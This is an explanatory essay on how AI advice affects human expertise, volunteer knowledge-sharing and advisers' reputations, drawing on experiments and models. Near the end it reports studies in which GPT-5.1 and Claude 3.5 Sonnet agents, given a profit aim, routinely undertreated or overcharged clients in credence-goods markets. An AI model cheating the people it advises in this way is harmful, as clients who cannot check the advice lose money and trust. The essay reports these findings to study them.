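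Other critics say people learn for the sake of learning. The blogger neosimbionte, in *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, lists curiosity, vanity, play and rebellion among the reasons people learn. Kallel and El Louadi add that doctors, lawyers and engineers must consider their licences, liability and reputations. These are arguments against the assumption that effort is highly elastic. Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree, saying that the years of training required in medicine make effort less elastic.

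Nobody has measured this elasticity, so neither side can say whether any profession is above the threshold. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or firms that get AI assistants at different times, and counting public contributions rather than hours of work. They would also count people who contribute less separately from people who stop altogether. Such a study would measure only the short-run response, and habits of learning may take a generation to change. Curious people also may not share what they learn. Someone who learns to program for fun with a chatbot may never write any of it down for others.

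People in the model also cannot react when the advice fails, because they choose their effort before they receive it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which some people learn for themselves and others copy an AI. Copying takes little effort but does not make the population better off, because the AI has less to learn from when fewer people find things out. The problem disappears if people who copy a wrong answer can go back and learn the right one. That works for a program that crashes, but less well for medical or financial advice, which is often a credence good, so the client may never discover the mistake.

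The third objection is that machines can also add to general knowledge, contrary to the assumption that only human effort does. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. AI may also help people share what they learn, for instance by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a publishable report.

Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in two extensions. If machines supply a steady flow of new general knowledge, the stock never reaches zero, although it still falls as advice gets more accurate. If better machines also improve pooling, the result depends on whether the gain from pooling outgrows the loss from reduced effort. They assume that pooling capacity grows exponentially with accuracy at a rate *η*, and find that general knowledge still falls to zero in the limit if *η* is below half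 the elasticity of effort. Machines therefore need to improve pooling less to prevent this if people cut their effort less.

A machine's contributions are most trustworthy where they can be checked automatically. A computer can verify a mathematical proof or run a program to see whether it works, so a model can learn from its own attempts without new posts from volunteers. This may be why coding models kept improving as Stack Overflow declined. Where nothing checks the output, a model that trains on machine-written text can get worse, because errors build up and unusual cases disappear. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) shows that this deterioration can leave people worse off overall if they rely on the model instead of doing the work themselves.

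Programming is therefore the field where volunteers' answers have declined most visibly, and one where machines can most easily do without them. Advice about an illness or a pension may take years to prove right or wrong. If doctors stopped writing up unusual cases, a machine could not replace their reports by experimenting on itself, though it might learn something from patients who reported back on how they were.

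## Reputation: how advisers are judged when machines can advise

Someone who won't know for years whether their pension advice was good can still judge the adviser by asking other clients, looking at past results and noticing how the adviser works. Machines affect this judgement in three ways. An adviser who visibly relies on a machine may look less able. Good advisers may become harder to tell from poor ones, because a machine helps both give good answers. And reputation, which discourages human advisers from cheating clients who can't judge the advice, may not have the same effect on machines.

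### What an adviser reveals by following the machine

Suppose half of all advisers are skilled, and that skilled advisers override the machine's recommendation 30% of the time while unskilled ones never do. A client who sees an adviser follow the machine should lower the chance that the adviser is skilled from 50% to 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85), while one who sees an override can be certain that the adviser is skilled. Unskilled advisers are therefore tempted to override the machine even without a good reason.

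If unskilled advisers override the machine 10% of the time, an adviser who overrides it has only a 75% chance of being skilled. If they override it 30% of the time, an override gives no information about skill. They may override it less often than that because somebody may find out later who was right.

Weitzner (2024) models this in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*. A worker predicts which of two outcomes will happen, such as whether an investment will pay off. The manager sees the machine's prediction, the worker's prediction and then the outcome. Skilled workers are more accurate than the machine, and unskilled workers are less accurate. Only the workers know whether they are skilled, and all of them want the manager to think they are.

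The firm would do best if unskilled workers always copied the machine and skilled ones always trusted themselves. Weitzner proves that this can't last, because any override would then be proof of skill, even a wrong one, and unskilled workers would start overriding too. Instead, unskilled workers override the machine in some of the cases where they disagree with it, just often enough that following and overriding are equally good for their reputations. Without a machine, the problem doesn't arise, because workers can look skilled only by being right.

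The first column of figures below is Weitzner's own example. The second solves the same equations for larger differences in accuracy.

| | Small differences | Large differences |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of unskilled workers alone | 55% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the machine alone | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy of skilled workers alone | 62% | 90% |
| Disagreements in which unskilled workers follow the machine | 1.5% | 45% |
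| Average accuracy of all workers without the machine | 58.5% | 75% |
| Average accuracy of all workers with the machine | 58.5% | 79.5% |
| Average accuracy if unskilled workers always followed the machine | 61% | 85% |

In the first case, the machine is almost useless to the firm because unskilled workers nearly always ignore it. A firm that foresaw this might not buy the machine, which would protect human work. But in both cases the workers do slightly worse with the machine than the machine does alone, so a firm that could do without them would have a reason to dismiss all of them, even the skilled ones. Concern for reputation can therefore either delay crowding-out or make it complete.

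A firm could avoid the problem by hiding the machine's prediction from the manager, who then couldn't tell whether a forecast overrode it. Weitzner doubts this would work, because whoever maintains the machine will want to see its predictions.

Unskilled workers follow the machine more often as it gets more accurate. The model also assumes that skilled workers can beat the machine. Once a machine is better than everyone at a task, a manager has no reason to see overriding it as a sign of skill, and may see it as poor judgement.

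### When an evaluator can see who used the AI

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether people avoid AI to protect their image. In July 2025 Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After giving a first answer, they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

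The company would offer 30% of the workers a second job at double the pay, and ratings from a human resources specialist would influence who got it. For a random third of the workers, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was supposed to rate them only on how accurate they would be if they repeated the task with the same AI.

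| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The falls in AI use and accuracy are both significant at the 1% level. Workers lost about as much accuracy as if they had ignored some of the AI's recommendations at random, and they did not become better at spotting its mistakes. They also spent about 10% longer on their first answers, though this increase was only marginally significant and those answers were no more accurate. A measure of human effort would therefore have shown slight crowding-in while the quality of the work fell.

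Half of the workers whose AI use was visible also learned that the specialist had been assured of their good record on Upwork, but this made no difference. Some said afterwards that the assurance had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose which strength to emphasise in public feedback for future employers. When the feedback would not mention AI use, 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8% when they expected it to show whether they had used more AI than average. Effort was the most popular choice in both groups, so they may also have worried about looking lazy.

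The workers were right to expect a penalty for using AI, at least from people like themselves. Ninety-three of those who returned for the second job rated other workers' results, and earned more if the person they were paired with did well. They still marked people down for using AI. Three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

This penalty may be rational. If two workers finish with the same accuracy, the one who switched less probably had more right answers to begin with and may do better next time. But the AI was more accurate than any worker alone, and anyone who had always accepted its answer would have scored 85%, well above the average. Penalising AI use encouraged workers to give up accuracy that the employer wanted.

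Image labelling is very different from medicine or pensions, and these workers barely knew their employer. Almog argues that the effect may be larger in ordinary jobs, where the criteria for promotion are vaguer. It could be smaller for a doctor whose patients have known her for years, although the failed reassurance is some evidence against that.

Professionals seem to judge one another similarly. Almog cites a 2025 study by Haiyang Yang and colleagues in which doctors read descriptions of other doctors and thought those who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. Experiments by Reif, Larrick and Soll, also from 2025, found that people at work think less of colleagues who use AI.

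Weitzner cites a 2013 study by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. Patients who now use chatbots themselves may be more tolerant. Knowing that AI had helped made little difference to how closely customers of the German savings bank followed their bankers' advice, so clients may not mind AI as long as a person has the final say.

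### Skilled experts who do without the machine

In Weitzner's model, the unskilled ignore good advice. In *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, Erlei and Meub (2024) found in two online experiments that skilled experts may also refuse a machine that would make them more accurate. Participants played in groups of one skilled expert, two unskilled experts and three clients. Skilled experts diagnosed the client's problem correctly 75% of the time and unskilled experts 50% of the time. Clients could recognise each expert from round to round but never learned who was skilled.

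After ten rounds, experts could rent an algorithm that raised anyone's accuracy to as much as 90%. Clients could see who had rented it, and the cost went onto the client's bill. The table shows how many experts rented it in the first round it was available.

| Experiment | Unskilled experts | Skilled experts |
|---|---|---|
| First, with 14 more rounds to come | 84% | 56% |
| Second, with 14 more rounds to come | 90% | 52% |
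| Second, with no more rounds to come | 79% | 67% |

Skilled experts probably didn't rent the algorithm less often just because they had less to gain. When Erlei and Meub offered some groups training instead, at the same price and with the same 90% accuracy, skilled and unskilled experts bought it about equally often. Training replaces the expert's old ability, but a client can't be sure that an expert with an algorithm will use it well, so the expert's own skill still matters. A skilled expert can therefore hope to stand out by not renting the algorithm.

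The role of reputation is less certain. In the last row, where experts had no future clients to impress, the gap between skilled and unskilled experts was not statistically significant. But each version of the second experiment had only about 25 skilled experts, so the difference between the 38-point and 12-point gaps could be due to chance.

Clients may also have misread an expert's decision to go without the algorithm. After the game, 51% of clients in the longer version of the second experiment thought that an expert who rented it was more likely to be skilled, and 32% thought the opposite. Skilled experts who went without it to look good may therefore have impressed only a minority of clients.

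Their refusal did little harm, though. The researchers calculated that, in the first experiment, a client of an honest unskilled expert gained 17 coins from the algorithm after paying for it, while a client of an honest skilled expert gained nothing. Because of reputation, the experts who used the algorithm were mostly those whose clients needed it. If the same pattern held in a hospital, the machine would complement junior doctors' work, and the most senior doctors would work much as before. That would be harmful if the machine could also catch senior doctors' mistakes.

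### When novices give good answers too

Suppose a website has as many experts as novices. Experts give a good answer 90% of the time and novices 30%, so a reader who sees a good answer can be 75% sure that an expert wrote it (0.9 ÷ 1.2). If AI raises the novices' rate to 80%, the reader can be only 53% sure (0.9 ÷ 1.7), barely above the 50% chance of guessing correctly without seeing the answer.

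Readers can also look at an author's earlier answers, but they now need far more of them. Before AI, a careful reader would have needed about four answers from a typical expert to be 95% sure of the author's expertise. Now they would need about 80, because each good answer is weaker evidence. Experts also have less reason to write good answers, since one used to raise a new reader's estimate of the author's expertise by 25 percentage points and now raises it by three.

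People who only want an answer are no worse off, since novices are now right much more often. People are harmed when they use easy questions to choose an adviser for hard ones. Suppose AI does not help with hard problems, which experts still solve 90% of the time and novices 30%. Before AI, a client who chose an adviser because of one good answer to an easy question had a 75% chance of getting a hard problem solved. With AI, that chance falls to 62%.

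Paid experts may lose income too. If a client would pay £60 more for a known expert than for a known novice, they should pay £45 more for someone who is 75% likely to be an expert, but only £32 more if the likelihood is 53%. An expert who needs an extra £40 per consultation to justify years of training would stay at 75% and leave at 53%. Machines would then have driven out experts whose advice they can't replace on hard problems.

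The researcher Kenny Ching calls this loss of distinction "signal compression", according to TechRadar. He studied Stack Overflow, where users earn reputation points when others vote for their posts. InfrastructureNews reports that high-reputation users began to withdraw faster in 2022, as generative AI tools became more widely available. Ching thinks they left because their expertise no longer stood out from a chatbot's answers, not because they couldn't compete with the technology.

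Ching reportedly found that respected users left faster than before. This seems to conflict with del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that beginners and experienced users cut their posting by similar amounts after ChatGPT's release, but both findings could be true if other users also left faster. The del Rio-Chanona study was also earlier and covered only the first six months, and experts may take longer to give up a site where they have spent years building a reputation.

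Signal compression is only one possible reason volunteers left, since they also had far fewer questions to answer. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so it can't explain departures earlier that year.

Kim and colleagues' results also count against Ching's explanation. If AI had made novices look like experts, readers should have accepted a larger share of novices' answers, but they accepted a smaller share. Readers could apparently still tell good answers from bad ones, though perhaps only because the questions had become harder.

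Harder questions may partly restore the value of expertise. In research described by Knowledge at Wharton, Neha Sharma found that many routine coding questions appear to have moved to AI tools, while more novel problems still need human experts. An expert who can solve such a problem stands out as much as ever. But novices used to build a reputation by answering routine questions, and that is now much harder. Established experts have points from before 2022, when a machine could not have earned them, so signal compression may do more to keep new experts out than to drive established ones away.

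### Whether reputation keeps advisers honest

Reputation can discourage cheating only if clients notice the cheating. In the first of the 2024 experiments, clients could see which treatment they got but not whether they had needed it. In the rounds with the algorithm, a client whose expert had given too little treatment was about 21 percentage points more likely to switch to another expert in the next round. Too much treatment changed that likelihood by only about 4 points. Overtreatment is harder to notice because the client's problem still goes away.

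Renting the algorithm did not change how often experts intended to cheat. Once the algorithm was available, overall undertreatment fell from 29% to 25% of the cases where it was possible, and overtreatment fell from 55% to 49%. Both fell slightly more when experts could buy training instead. These figures compare earlier and later rounds, so experience with the game may explain some of the change.

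A chatbot could benefit from the same blind spot if it sends people for tests they don't need, because most of them will get a reassuring result and think well of the chatbot.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 act as experts and four as clients for 16 rounds. In half of the markets, clients could recognise the experts they had used before. The table compares the results with those of a 2011 experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, in which people played much the same game. No rule prevented experts from giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one.

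| Experts | Undertreatment: without → with reputation | Overcharging: without → with reputation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% → 64% | 79% → 62% |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated aim | 100% → 87% | 62% → 100% |
| GPT-5.1, aim: its own profit | 100% → 100% | 99% → 95% |
| GPT-5.1, aim: fairness | 2% → 5% | 4% → 21% |
| GPT-5.1, aim: highest total payoff | 6% → 3% | 7% → 7% |

Reputation made people somewhat more honest. Its effect on the machines was inconsistent, and much smaller than the effect of the aim the researchers gave them. With no stated aim, GPT-5.1 overcharged more when reputation was present, but in a separate analysis of what the experts intended to do in every case, overcharging fell slightly. Reputation also led the fairness-minded experts to plan about 22 percentage points more overtreatment.

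Part of the problem was that the machines playing the clients chose mainly by price and kept going back to experts who had cheated them. In the markets with profit-seeking experts and reputation, the four clients together earned about $55 over the 16 rounds. They would have earned $102 if they had never seen an expert. Human clients might have learned faster, so the experiment is a better guide to a future in which people send software to find them an adviser than to how people deal with chatbots now.

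Human clients do treat human and machine experts differently when they cannot judge them by reputation. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* also includes one-round experiments with people as clients. When nothing prevented cheating, 66% of clients were willing to use a human expert, compared with 44% to 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. They were right to be wary of the machine, which aimed to maximise the expert's profit and always cheated when it could. Most of the human experts treated and charged every client honestly, though about 30% planned to cheat at least one.

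When the rules required experts to solve the problem, clients no longer preferred humans, and about 77% used an expert whether it was human or machine. A law that makes companies liable for their chatbots' mistakes could therefore protect patients and also remove one of human doctors' advantages.

Telling clients what the AI aims to do can have a similar effect or the opposite one. In another experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to an AI. When the AI always aimed to maximise the expert's profit, telling clients so raised the share who chose a human from 20% to 53%. When experts could choose the AI's aim, the share of clients who chose an AI that aimed for the highest total payoff for both sides rose from 20% to 58% if clients could see that aim. Human experts and profit-seeking AIs both lost clients.

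So disclosing a machine's aim protects human advisers from machines whose aims conflict with the client's, but exposes them to competition from machines that clients have good reason to trust. In the experiment, the researchers guaranteed that the stated aim was true. A company's own assurance would be less credible, so a human adviser's reputation may remain valuable until someone independent can check a chatbot's aim.

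### Human attention as a mark of quality

When a machine can write a thoughtful letter in seconds, the letter no longer shows that an adviser has thought about the client, though an hour's meeting still does. Because machines make other signs of attention easy to produce, advisers might spend more time with clients, even if the extra time adds nothing to the advice.

Spending an hour with a client can be a sign of quality if good advisers keep their clients for longer, even though the hour costs a poor adviser just as much. Suppose an adviser earns £80 a year in profit from each client, and a free first meeting costs £100 in time. A good adviser who expects the client to stay for ten years will earn £800, so the meeting is worth offering. A poor adviser whose clients find out and leave after a year will earn only £80, and so won't offer it.

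Attention signals good advice only if clients eventually find out whether the advice was good. If they never can, as with a pure credence good, a poor adviser also keeps clients for ten years and finds the same meeting worth holding. Attention should therefore be a better guide to a physiotherapist, whose patients soon know whether they can walk, than to someone who recommends a pension. Advisers could also fake attention, and a personal phone call may no longer be evidence of quality once a machine can make it.

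The 2024 experiments offer the closest evidence that clients reward unaided work. Overall, renting the algorithm had no clear effect on how many clients an expert attracted. But skilled experts attracted more clients when they went without it and charged prices that gave them no reason to cheat. Erlei and Meub found no such benefit for unskilled experts or with other prices, so working without a machine seems to help only experts who are skilled and visibly honest. The experiments did not test whether clients reward experts for giving them more time.

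If attention becomes a mark of quality, human advisers could work as many hours as before but see fewer people. An adviser with 50 hours a week for meetings could see 150 clients for 20 minutes each or 50 clients for an hour each. If she switches from the shorter meetings to the longer ones to show that she isn't leaving the work to a machine, her hours stay the same, but 100 people a week lose their human adviser.
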